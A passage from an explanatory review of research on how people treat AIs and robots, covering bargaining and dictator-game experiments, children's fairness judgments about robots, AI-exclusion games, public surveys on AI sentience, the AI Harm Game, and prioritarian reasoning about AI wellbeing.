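| de Melo and colleagues | It acted on a person's behalf | Not tested | No |

Every agent in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment acted for someone, so the exploitation they found in repeated games isn't evidence that beneficiaries don't matter. That exploitation is compatible with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that a beneficiary closes most, but not all, of the gap.

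An older experiment had a similar result. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch had 194 people in the United States divide 20 lottery tickets in an ultimatum game and another 20 in an impunity game, where proposers keep their share even if the offer is refused. Participants offered an average of 7.13 tickets to a person and 6.29 to an agent deciding on a person's behalf, a difference of about 4% of the total. The difference was about the same in both games. Proposers had no reason to fear a refusal in the impunity game, so expecting agents to accept less isn't the only reason people offer them less. The researchers suggest that people feel more distant from someone who is represented by an agent.

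*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with von Schenk and colleagues' findings. In groups of three, 2,234 people bargained over 12 points for ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the other players' screens labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned 18% less per round. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from the smaller shares they got when they were included.

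Half the groups read that some players might be AI agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. Supposed AIs earned 16.0 pence less per round than humans under the first description and 14.8 pence less under the second. The difference between these two gaps is close to zero, though the researchers narrowly failed to rule out an effect large enough to interest them.

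### Why would it matter in some games and not others?

The cost of being generous explains much of the difference between the experiments' results. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, the estimated *b* towards a machine with a beneficiary was about 0.25, so the average participant would give up a third of a pound, but not a whole pound, to give someone a pound. Some of the choices offered such a trade. In the Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues, proposers had to give up a full point for each point the AI gained, while responders could help for free, which would explain why only the responses changed. Players in Godazgar and colleagues' groups also divided a fixed number of points, so an average *b* of 0.25 would have little effect there too.

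This explanation is incomplete because people differ. Some must have a *b* above 0.5, and at least these people should be more generous when a person receives the AI's money. Ozkes and colleagues did find people more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. Fu and colleagues had 26 students per group, so they could easily have missed a small increase in offers.

Uncertainty about payment is a weaker explanation. In Osaka, there was only a 50% chance that an AI's earnings would determine a student's pay, but there was also only a 50% chance that students would be paid what they had earned themselves. Giving up a point therefore reduced a student's own pay by half a point on average and raised someone else's by about half a point, the same trade-off as if both payments were certain. Students may not have reasoned like this, but responders and proposers faced the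 same odds, so the odds can't easily explain why only responders changed their behaviour.

Wording probably matters more. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants who would receive the money. Godazgar and colleagues said only that another player *might* have delegated to an AI, and left participants to infer that this player would get the points. Their other description didn't rule out a human beneficiary either, so participants may not have seen much difference between the two. Players also had little time to think about who was behind a label, because rounds lasted at most two minutes and the points lost value by the second. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to seeing "AI" on a screen than of what they would do if they knew a person would lose money.

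Fu and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions vague so that students wouldn't feel pressed to be generous, but some students may have misunderstood them. A student might have thought she could be paid what the AI earned in her own game, when any AI earnings she received would really come from a game against someone else. She would then have a selfish reason to accept 40 points, since she would get either her 40 or the AI's 60. She would also have a selfish reason to raise her own offers, because a refusal would lose her both possible payments. Average offers hardly rose, so this mistake probably wasn't common.

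Repetition could also matter. Von Schenk and colleagues' participants faced no consequences in later rounds, whereas people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also think about what their partner will do next. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no gap, while Karpus and colleagues, who mostly named no beneficiary, did. Having a human beneficiary could explain this difference, but so could the countries or the agents, which also differed between the two experiments. People still exploited Karpus and colleagues' AI when an institution was named as the beneficiary, perhaps because an institution doesn't count as a person who loses out. Nobody seems to have run a repeated game in which the same AI earns money for a named person, for an institution or for nobody.

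### How to check a study

Concluding that people were fair or unfair *to an AI* requires knowing who was paid, what participants were told about the payment, and whether they understood it.

The actual payment can be quite different from what participants are told about it. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, people lost money because others thought they were AIs. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, a computer script played every counterpart, so no person received the money even when participants thought one would. What participants were told matters more for explaining their choices than who was actually paid. If they were told nothing about who would get the money, some will have made a convenient guess. Low generosity is then poor evidence that they would treat an AI just as badly if they knew it earned money for someone.

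Understanding is the hardest of these to check. Many experimenters make participants pass a quiz on the rules, but a person can know how the points add up and not know who will receive them. It helps if the researchers asked participants, before they made their choices, who would get the AI's money, and if they included a partner that nobody could want to help, such as a rock or a coin flip.

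## Do onlookers call an unequal split unfair when an AI gets less?

Children say it is unfair to give a robot less than a child, but not as unfair as giving another child less, and this difference grows as they get older. Most adults seem to think a robot should get some share, especially of things it can use, and they compensate an AI when someone else leaves it out of a game. It is less clear whether they think worse of the person who treated the AI unfairly.

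### Why ask someone with nothing at stake?

How a player splits money with an AI may not show what she thinks is fair. She may give it nothing because she wants to keep the money, even if she thinks this is unfair, or offer it half only because she fears it will refuse. An onlooker neither gains nor loses by the split, so neither motive can affect her judgment. She also has less reason to make excuses. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, for example, players conveniently guessed that nobody received the machine's money.

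The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't describe an onlooker, because *a* and *b* both concern gaps between one's own payoff and someone else's. So researchers have to ask onlookers how fair a split is, or give them a way to change the split.

Onlookers' answers have their own weaknesses, because onlookers can easily call for generosity when they give up nothing themselves. They may also call a split unfair because they object to the behaviour of whoever made it, even if they don't mind that the AI got less.

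### A sticker for one child or for the bin

Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023), in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, tested 273 children aged 4 to 9 in two experiments. In the first, 139 children in the United States watched a short story over Zoom about two characters. One was always a child, and the other was either a second child or a robot, shown in a picture. The experimenter said that both had done a good job tidying the house but that only one sticker was left as a prize. The experimenter could give it to the first child or throw it away, and gave it to the child.

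The robot had no chance of getting the sticker, and the child who got it had done nothing wrong. A child who objected therefore could not have been hoping to help the robot, and had no wrongdoing to punish. She would have to think that wasting the sticker was better than giving it to only one of the two. Dictator and ultimatum games can't isolate this dislike of inequality, because giving money away also helps the recipient and refusing an offer also punishes the proposer.

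The psychologists Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson devised this task for human recipients. Children don't discard the spare item simply because they enjoy throwing things away. In a similar task in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, 95 of 120 children shared a spare item when doing so created no inequality. When taking it meant ending up with more than another child, 28 of 120 took it and the rest threw it away. Shaw and Olson also found that children handed over the spare item if the other "recipient" was a box.

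In a study by Ayalon and colleagues, children rated an unequal split from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair). The average rating was 1.53 when a child missed out and 2.05 when a robot did. The children thought leaving out the robot was fairer than leaving out a child, but still a little unfair.

The experimenter then asked whether to take the sticker back and throw it away. When a child had missed out, 58% of the children said yes, compared with 41% when the robot had. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is unclear whether children treat the two cases differently when they can undo the split. It is still striking that four in ten would take a sticker from a child because a robot didn't have one. Some children may have said yes because an adult's question sounded like a suggestion.

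The children also rated how angry the one who missed out would be, on another scale from 1 to 4. They expected the robot to be about as angry as a child (3.17 for the robot, 3.28 for the child). They still thought it fairer to leave out the robot than a child, so expecting the robot to mind less can't be the whole explanation.

### The gap grows with age

Ayalon and colleagues suspected that the picture had led children to imagine a robot like those in films. In the second experiment, 134 children in Israel first watched an 11-second video of the robot moving jerkily. Each child then judged both stories, one in which a child missed out and one in which the robot did.

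On average, the children rated the split at 1.84 when a child missed out and 2.37 when the robot did. That gap is almost the same as in the first experiment, so the video doesn't seem to have changed their overall judgment much. But they now expected the robot to be less angry than a child (2.59 versus 3.31), and they were significantly less willing to take the sticker away when the robot had missed out.

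The averages conceal a large difference between the youngest and oldest children.

| Second experiment | Fairness when a child missed out | Fairness when the robot missed out | Expected anger of the child | Expected anger of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4 and 5 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Ages 8 and 9 | 1.49 | 2.78 | 3.59 | 1.78 |

The youngest children didn't clearly distinguish between leaving out the robot and leaving out the child. The oldest thought it very unfair to leave out a child, but rated leaving out the robot closer to "a little fair" than to "a little unfair". In the first experiment, too, older children judged leaving out a child more harshly than younger ones did, while ratings for leaving out the robot didn't change with age.

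The young children said firmly that both the robot and the child would be angry. Children who didn't understand the task would probably have answered at random, with averages near the middle of the scale.

Having each child judge both stories probably exaggerated the differences. In the first story they heard, 8- and 9-year-olds rated a child's anger at 3.32 and the robot's at 2.13, a gap of 1.2 points. In the second story, which they could compare with the first, the gap was 2.5 points. Only 37 children were this age, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is significant even in the first story.

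Neither experiment included a toy or a box in place of the robot, so the younger children may have been applying a rule about equal prizes to any character or object in the story, much as some adults share money with rocks.

### Does it matter what there is to share?

Ayalon and colleagues chose stickers over food because children might be more likely to think a robot could value them. But a sticker may still be worth nothing to a robot, and older children are more likely to realize this. The change with age could therefore partly reflect what children learn about robots' needs, and not only how they think robots deserve to be treated.

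In *Sharing electricity over money*, Potinteu, Said and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people, and then another 310, to judge the outcomes of dictator games between a human and a robot. The first group judged splits of money and of access to electricity, and the second also judged splits of food and electronic tools. Across both groups, only about 24% of responses favoured giving the robot nothing. People were more willing to see the human share electricity than money. In the second group, they favoured sharing tools even more than electricity, and food less.

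A simple explanation for this order is that some resources are more useful to robots than others. Robots run on electricity and might use tools, but they don't eat. Money's usefulness to them is less clear, but in the survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, most people doubted that machines need or want it.

*All inequality is not equal* found that even 6- to 8-year-olds try to equalize the value of what each person has, not the number of items. When one recipient had previously received less of something cheap, the children tended to give each recipient one expensive item instead of giving that recipient both.

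If adults think the same way, someone could give a robot no money and still consider the split equal. Nearly all the games described so far used money or points, so they may understate how fairly people would treat an AI when dividing something it needs. People's small gifts to robots when real money is at stake, which Dev and colleagues also found, would then partly reflect their views about whether robots need money.

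People may favour giving a robot electricity for reasons unrelated to fairness. A robot with a flat battery is no use to its owner, and the electricity costs very little. To test this, researchers could tell onlookers that the robot's work benefits nobody, or that every hour the robot charges is an hour the human can't use the socket.

Onlookers who thought robots more trustworthy also favoured giving them larger amounts. They may see a trustworthy robot as more deserving, or may just be less worried about what it will do with its share. Potinteu and colleagues' results don't show that onlookers want robots to have as much as people. Someone who approves of giving a robot a tenth might still want a person to get half.

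### Leaving an AI out of a game

In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) had 244 participants each play Cyberball, an online game of throwing a virtual ball, with an AI agent and another human. In some games, the other human threw the ball to both the participant and the AI. In others, the other human threw it only to the participant, who could decide whether to throw it to the AI.

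Brogan reports in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, published by the researchers' university, that when a human player left out an AI, participants made up for it most of the time by throwing to the AI more. They also felt more sympathy for an AI that had been left out. However, they didn't think less of the human who had ignored it, whereas people in earlier experiments tended to dislike a player who left out another person.

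Zhou and colleagues conclude that people include an AI "mindlessly", meaning they follow a social rule without considering whether it applies. When people stop to think, as they do when judging the human player, they don't treat the AI as comparable to a person. This supports a limited version of Nass and colleagues' hypothesis. The comparison with human victims is rather loose, though, because it relies on previously published experiments.

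The participants were between 18 and 62, and the younger ones were less likely to compensate the AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ayalon and colleagues' finding that older children distinguished more sharply between robots and people. A difference between a 4-year-old and a 9-year-old probably reflects how children develop, while a difference between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old could reflect when they grew up. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the difference among adults, because Zhou and colleagues also looked at how often participants used such agents and found that only age affected whether people included the AI.

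### Is a turn with the ball like a share of the money?

The norm of including an AI in a ball game is probably different from the norm of giving it a fair share. Someone who throws the ball gives up nothing lasting, since it soon comes back. The game also depends on taking turns, and a three-player game is hardly worth playing if one player never gets the ball. A participant could throw to the AI for the sake of the game, without any view on what the AI is owed.

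Experiments with robots suggest that people include a machine even when they know full well that it is one. In *A Study on Social Inclusion of Humanoid Robots* (Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024), people played Cyberball, a ball-tossing game, with a robot before and after learning how its mechanics and software worked. They brought the robot back into the game equally often both times. In *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented* (Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska, 2022), people included a humanoid robot more after the researchers had presented it as an artificial system.

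The oldest children in Ayalon and colleagues' study, by contrast, minded much less about the robot missing out on a sticker as they came to see it as a machine. If inclusion and fair division were the same norm, we would expect learning about the machine to affect both in the same way. The evidence that they differ is only suggestive, since the inclusion experiments used ball games and the fair-division experiments used children's judgments about prizes.

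The contrast also fits the dictator games, in which people treated an AI worse than a person mainly when the AI's gain came at their own expense. A ball game has no such conflict, but researchers could create one by paying each player a few cents for every catch. If people still threw the ball to the AI as often as to a person, this would be much better evidence that they think it should get an equal share.

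Objecting to harm also doesn't imply a belief in equal shares. Ayalon and colleagues give the example of a pet dog, which most people think it is wrong to hurt, though they don't necessarily think it unfair to give a treat to a person and not to the dog. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 participants videos of people mistreating robots, and found that how human the robot looked determined whether viewers gave it moral consideration. As with the dog, a viewer could object to someone kicking a humanoid robot and still see no reason to pay it.

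### Adults' verdicts when an AI stands in for a person

The largest recent experiments on adult onlookers involve an AI that acts for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, so they were reporting what they thought others would say. Their earnings did not depend on how the players divided the money.

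In the American experiment, participants rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Their ratings were about the same whether a person refused or a language model refused on a person's behalf, including for low offers. Onlookers therefore seem to accept an AI holding out for a fair share when a person will get the money, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would think an AI entitled to a fair share for itself.

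The results were different when the language model made the offer and a person refused it. For low offers, participants' ratings did not differ reliably between refusing an AI and refusing a person. But they rated refusing a generous offer, of 6 to 10 units out of 10, as more acceptable if it came from an AI. The differences were 0.12 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, at most about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat appropriate" and "very appropriate".

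Niszczota and Antoniou had expected a larger effect for low offers. One possible reason for the result is that refusing a generous person's offer is rude because it rejects their kindness, whereas people may not see an AI's offer as kind. But in Borthakur and colleagues' experiment, players turned down generous offers more often when they came from a person, so onlookers' views of what is acceptable may be a poor guide to what players do.

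The British experiment shows that onlookers can also disapprove of an AI making the decision at all. Participants rated how appropriate splits were in a dictator game when made by a person or by a language model on a person's behalf. They rated an equal split the most appropriate in both cases, but they rated the AI's splits lower than the person's whenever 7 pounds or less out of 10 was given away. They rated even the equal split 0.20 points lower when the AI made it, which greed can hardly explain. If a study has an AI both make a split and benefit from it, a low rating may therefore have nothing to do with how much the AI gets.

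### Would onlookers punish someone for being unfair to an AI?

Economists use a third-party punishment game to test whether people will enforce fairness for others. One player divides money with a second. A third player, who isn't affected by the split, can pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Because punishing costs the third player money, the choice to punish is harder to dismiss as insincere than a rating is. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a 60-round version of this game to compare human punishers with language models. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind in which the victim is an AI.

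Zhou and colleagues' participants helped the AI without thinking worse of the human. That might mean people wouldn't punish on an AI's behalf, though people often prefer helping to punishing even when the victim is human. In six experiments on unfair splits of money, reported in *An exploration of third parties’ preference for compensation over punishment*, onlookers preferred compensating the victim to punishing the offender, even if the offender was repeatedly unfair. When they couldn't compensate the victim, most did nothing. An experiment that offered only punishment could therefore make people seem indifferent to an AI even if they would have compensated it.

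People do sometimes condemn those who mistreat robots. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports that viewers of robot-abuse videos felt moral disgust at people who mistreated a four-legged, animal-like robot. Many were less troubled by the abuse of a six-legged "spider", and some said it was no big deal because the robot couldn't feel pain. People may judge physical abuse more harshly than exclusion from a ball game because they think violence shows that a person is cruel, regardless of the victim.

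Experiments on plagiarism help separate condemning a wrongdoer from taking the victim's side. In *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026), 1,705 people judged a woman who enters a poetry contest with a poem she didn't write. In the first experiment, participants rated how immoral this was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.67 if the poem came from ChatGPT, 5.65 if a friend had written it for her, and 6.18 if she had copied it from a little-known blog. People condemned her strongly even when no human author had lost anything, presumably in part because she was claiming credit she hadn't earned.

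In two later experiments, Brake and colleagues varied whether the source gave permission. People judged the woman more harshly if a friend or the blog had refused, but not if ChatGPT had. When the source agreed, people's judgments did not differ by source.

If people think about money in the same way, dislike of greed alone might lead them to pay to punish someone who kept everything and left an AI with nothing. Researchers could test whether people were acting on the AI's behalf by varying whether it had agreed to the split. Onlookers who punish on the AI's behalf should be more lenient if it had agreed, while those who only dislike greed should punish just as much.

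## Does it matter whether people think the AI can suffer?

It matters somewhat. People show more concern for an AI when they think it can feel. But many pass up money to avoid "hurting" a chatbot even though they doubt it can feel anything, and only a minority of Americans say that AIs with feelings would count morally. Almost all of this evidence is about harming an AI rather than denying it a fair share.

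### Feeling and planning

In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of characters including a baby, a dog, God and a robot. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, which the researchers called "experience" and "agency". Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and joy. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and it includes memory, self-control and telling right from wrong. People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency. They thought the robot had some agency but could hardly feel.

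People thought that characters with more agency deserved more blame for doing wrong, and that characters with more experience deserved more protection from harm.

Many philosophers also think moral standing depends on the capacity to feel. Harming someone means making things worse for them, and pain makes things worse for a baby even though the baby can't plan. A chess program plans very well, but if it feels nothing when it loses, it is hard to say how losing makes it worse off. Other philosophers think having goals is enough, because someone can frustrate a being's goals even if it feels nothing.

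*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) tested how people respond to AI they think of as autonomous or sentient (able to feel), in experiments with 2,702 participants. Thinking of an AI as sentient increased moral consideration for it more than thinking of it as autonomous did. Perceived autonomy had the larger effect on how threatening the AI seemed. So believing that an AI can feel does affect people's concern for it, at least when they are rating the AI and give up nothing by being kind to it.

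### What do Americans believe?

Few Americans think today's AI can feel. The best record of their views is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which a nonprofit has run with nationally representative samples since 2021. The newest results, from 1,344 adults surveyed in November 2026, appear in the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) and in a news report by Gault (2026), *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*.

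| View | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some AIs are already sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle (the beings that count morally) | 48% | 37% |
| There should be a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| Sentient AIs will be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |

In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, more people saw AI as having emotions, but by 2026 this had fallen back to the 2021 level. Support for a ban rose steadily and stood at 62% in 2023.

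Americans became less morally concerned for sentient AIs between 2021 and 2026, although they were no less likely to think that such AIs exist. A change in beliefs about sentience therefore can't easily explain the drop. Growing fear of AI is a more likely cause, though five surveys, each of different people, can't establish that.

The questions about respect, welfare and the moral circle are explicitly about *sentient* AIs, so someone who thinks no AI can feel today could still say that one with feelings would count morally. In 2026, only 37% of respondents agreed that it would. Gault also reports that only 31% supported legal rights for AI and 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. Perhaps most people don't think the capacity to feel is enough for moral standing, or they may have ignored the word "sentient" and pictured the chatbots they know. Janet Pauketat, who led the survey,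 says people react as if sentient AIs were already here.

People may also refuse to believe that an AI could ever feel, whatever they are asked to imagine. In five experiments with 3,455 participants, *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* found that people attributed very little consciousness even to imagined future AIs that looked and behaved exactly like humans. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of both the public and AI practitioners strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will be capable of thought and consciousness. About half also strongly rejected the idea that AI models will need legal protection.

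However, many people are unsure whether sentient AIs exist. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% said they do, 45% said they don't and 38% weren't sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Colombatto and Fleming found that most Americans would grant language models some possibility of being conscious, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026). A person who thinks an AI probably feels nothing may still not want to risk hurting it.

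### Harming GPT-4o for a bonus

The AI Harm Game tests whether people will hurt an AI for money. In the latest version, reported in *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the United States played three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, they could "harm" the AI for a small bonus or leave it alone. The AI acted out suffering in vivid detail if they harmed it and expressed gratitude if they didn't.

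Participants generally doubted that AIs can suffer, but they harmed GPT-4o less than half the time, in an average of 1.4 of the three rounds (47%). They became less willing to harm it in later rounds. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI, while people who scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy were more willing.

*Reluctance to Harm AI* describes an earlier version in which the AI pleaded with the 394 participants to stop. The paper emphasizes how often people held back, but these participants harmed the AI for the bonus 60% of the time, or in an average of 1.8 of three rounds.

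It isn't clear why people held back. One possible reason is moral concern, which doesn't require believing that the AI can suffer. Suppose the bonus is 10 cents, and a participant thinks there is a 2% chance that GPT-4o suffers. If she would pay 10 dollars to spare someone that suffering, avoiding a 2% chance of it is worth 20 cents to her, so she should turn down the bonus, even though she could truthfully tell the researchers that she doubts AIs can suffer.

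Another possibility is that people give up the bonus for their own comfort because they dislike reading about suffering, just as they might look away from a violent film scene. *Reluctance to Harm AI* proposes an explanation in between, that people are morally averse to actively harming an AI that responds to what they do, even while they reject the idea that it has experiences.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to see. The purpose of a game with a button for harming an AI is fairly clear, and participants could look decent by giving up only a small bonus.

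Several explanations fit the decline over the three rounds. Someone who had harmed the AI once might have found its response upsetting, taken it as a sign that the AI could suffer after all, or realized what the experiment was about. Some people may also have harmed it the first time just to see what would happen.

The personality results also don't show whether people avoid harming the AI out of moral concern or discomfort. Selfish people care more about the bonus, so they should harm the AI more often in either case. People high in psychopathy tend to feel little concern for others, but they also tend to be less disturbed by signs of distress, so their behaviour fits both explanations.

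Letting people harm the AI without reading its response would help show why they hold back. If they held back mainly to avoid an unpleasant experience, they should take the bonus much more often. If they were worried about the AI, not reading the response shouldn't make harming it more acceptable to them. Researchers could also have the AI respond calmly to being harmed, to find out how many people refuse simply because they don't want to press a button marked "harm".

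Discomfort probably explains much of the result, because the displays were vivid and the bonus was small. But the 2% example shows why people's scepticism doesn't rule out genuine concern.

### Which AIs do people think it is worse to harm?

We can't tell from people's reactions to GPT-4o which of its features mattered. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared 11 features of AIs in a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to find out which product features matter to customers. Each of the 1,163 participants, all in the United States, made 13 choices between two AIs described side by side, picking the one it would be more morally wrong to harm.

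The descriptions covered seven of the 11 features, and the researchers varied each feature at random. For example, one AI might express emotions "to a great extent" and cooperate with humans "somewhat", while the other did neither. Random variation let the researchers compare how often people chose AIs with and without a given feature, because differences in the other features averaged out.

The table gives the effects of nine features, comparing "to a great extent" with "not at all", or a human-like body with no body.

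| Feature of the AI | Increase in how often people chose it as worse to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 percentage points |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

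The other two features, intelligence and purpose, also affected people's choices. People chose highly intelligent AIs 8.4 points more often than somewhat intelligent ones, and AIs intended for social companionship 8 to 12 points more often than AIs with other purposes, such as entertainment or work for a business.

Expressing emotions and acting on moral judgments had the two largest effects, which were similar in size, while avoiding damage came sixth. If only the capacity to feel mattered, we might expect expressing emotions and avoiding damage to come first. Gray, Gray and Wegner counted both morality and recognizing emotions as part of agency, not experience.

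Ladak and colleagues point out that four of the top five features concern how well an AI treats people. They suggest that people see AIs as a threat and so reserve their concern for those that seem to have good intentions. This is consistent with the AIMS results, in which concern fell as fear rose.

But people may also have taken these features as signs of feeling. The researchers deliberately described only behaviour, writing that an AI "expresses" emotions rather than has them, so that people who think machines can't feel could still answer. Others could assume that an AI with a sense of right and wrong also has feelings. When the researchers asked 20 more people to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen AIs whose features made the AIs seem more human.

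The experiment also didn't measure how wrong people thought it was to harm any of these AIs, because participants had to choose one of each pair even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. The choices were hypothetical, so people gave up nothing to protect the AI they chose.

Like the earlier version of the Harm Game, this experiment recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to a Prolific sample in 2024 and found less moral concern for AI than in the nationally representative sample, even after adjusting for demographic differences. In the Prolific sample, 11% thought sentient AIs exist and 64% said they don't. Americans in general might therefore be more reluctant to harm an AI than these experiments suggest, though they also see AI as riskier, which could have the opposite effect.

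### Not hurting an AI and giving it a share

People can object to harming an AI and still see no reason to share money with it. Ladak and colleagues' participants thought it was worse to harm an AI that cooperates with people. But in Karpus and colleagues' trust game, two thirds of Americans took all the money from an AI that had just cooperated with them. The two results are compatible if people think taking an AI's money doesn't hurt it.

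A person in the Harm Game should refuse the bonus if it is worth less to her than *p* × *c*, where *p* is the probability that the AI suffers and *c* is what she would pay to prevent that suffering. This threshold was 20 cents in the earlier example, and it doesn't depend on how much money the AI has. In a dictator game, the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that she will share only if *b*, her guilt at being ahead, is above 0.5. If she has the same 20-cent threshold but her *b* towards an AI is zero, she will refuse a 10-cent bonus to avoid hurting it, but keep all 10 dollars in the dictator game.

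A belief that the AI can suffer could increase *p*, because pain is bad for any being that feels it, without changing *b*, since money is good only for a being that can use it or wants it. Someone could come to believe that an AI feels pain and still think it has no use for half of 10 dollars.

Children in Ayalon and colleagues' first experiment likewise thought it fairer to leave out a robot than a child, although they expected both to be about equally angry. People can also treat an AI fairly without thinking that it feels much, as Wang and colleagues' students did with the "fair" agents. One possible reason is that they think whoever does the work should get part of the reward.

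The two motives can be hard to separate, because being left with too little can be harmful. Students in Chen and colleagues' study gave a robot far more when it would be scrapped if they gave too little. They were dividing money, but the threat gave them a reason to share even if they didn't care about equality. If they only wanted to save the robot, they should have given it just enough for maintenance.

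If the thesis on robots and rocks is right that people share partly to avoid harm but choose the amount out of inequity aversion, convincing people that an AI can suffer should lead more of them to give it something, but the average amount among those who give should stay about the same.

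## Do people give priority to the worst off when the worst off is an AI?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people give priority to an AI when it is the worst off. Many people will accept a smaller total benefit to help a person who is badly off. They seem less willing to do this for animals, since fewer than four in ten French people favoured making the least happy animals happier at the expense of the happiest. The closest experiments with robots don't show whether people would help an AI because it was worse off than someone else.

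### A formula for priority

Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for the worse off, choose the option with the largest sum of

m · g(w)

with one such term for each party. Here w is the party's wellbeing, meaning how well things are going for it. The function g turns wellbeing into moral value, and it rises ever more slowly, so each extra unit of wellbeing adds less value than the one before. The weight m depends on the kind of party. Someone who thinks an AI's wellbeing matters half as much as a person's would set m at 1 for people and 0.5 for AIs.

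Suppose g is the square root, a person's wellbeing is 100 and an AI's is 25. One more unit of wellbeing raises g from 10 to about 10.05 for the person, a gain of 0.05. The same unit raises g from 5 to about 5.10 for the AI, a gain of 0.10, which we multiply by m. The AI therefore gets priority only if m is above 0.5.

This threshold depends on how quickly g flattens. If g is the logarithm, the unit is worth about four times as much to the AI as to the person, so the AI comes first if m is above roughly 0.25. If g is a straight line, this is utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, and the AI comes first only if m is above 1.

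Giving priority to the worst off is different from valuing equality. Someone who values equality cares about the gap between the person and the AI, so she would see something good in lowering the person's wellbeing to 25 even if nobody gained, while a prioritarian would see only a loss. When children in Ayalon and colleagues' study wanted to throw away a sticker because a robot didn't have one, they weren't giving the robot priority, because it gained nothing.

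Priority also differs from maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls that ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off party is. Suppose we can give 1 unit to the AI at 25 or 5 units to the person at 100. Under maximin, we would help the AI. But if we take the square root of each party's well-being and weight the two parties equally, the person's 5 units add about 0.25 and the AI's unit adds only 0.10, so a prioritarian would help the person.

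*Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) gives two examples in which maximin and maximizing the total rank the options differently. In one, three people get either 1, 0 and 0 or 0.3 each. The first option has the larger total, but the worst off get more under the second. In the other, they get either 1, 0.9 and 0.1 or 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Someone who follows maximin is indifferent, although the first option is better for one person and worse for nobody. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the shares would choose the equal shares in the first example and the larger total in the second.

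### Three reasons to put the person first

Suppose a participant has one unit to give and chooses the person at 100 over the AI at 25. At least three views could lead her to do this.

| Her view | Value of the unit to the person | Value of the unit to the AI | A change that would lead her to choose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's wellbeing matters 40% as much as a person's | 0.05 | 0.04 | The AI is much worse off, with a wellbeing below 16 |
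| The AI has no wellbeing | 0.05 | 0 | Convincing evidence that it does |
| The worse off get no priority, and an AI's wellbeing matters 90% as much as a person's | 1 | 0.9 | The AI would gain more than 1.1 units |

Her choice alone doesn't tell us which of these she believes. It also doesn't show that she rejects priority for the worst off, since someone with either of the first two views could apply that priority consistently to people.

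Having no wellbeing is also different from having a wellbeing of zero. The square root rises most steeply near zero, so a being with a wellbeing of zero would have the strongest claim. If we scored everything without wellbeing as zero, rocks would take priority over people. Participants therefore have to decide whether an AI has wellbeing at all before they can decide whether it is badly off.

### The closest experiments with robots

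To test whether people give priority to a worse-off AI, researchers would need to vary how badly off the AI is and have people choose between it and someone better off. Chen and colleagues came close to varying this when they told students that a robot might be scrapped, but the students were choosing between the robot and themselves. In Potinteu and colleagues' study, many onlookers preferred to see a robot get electricity rather than money, but this may have nothing to do with how little the robot has.

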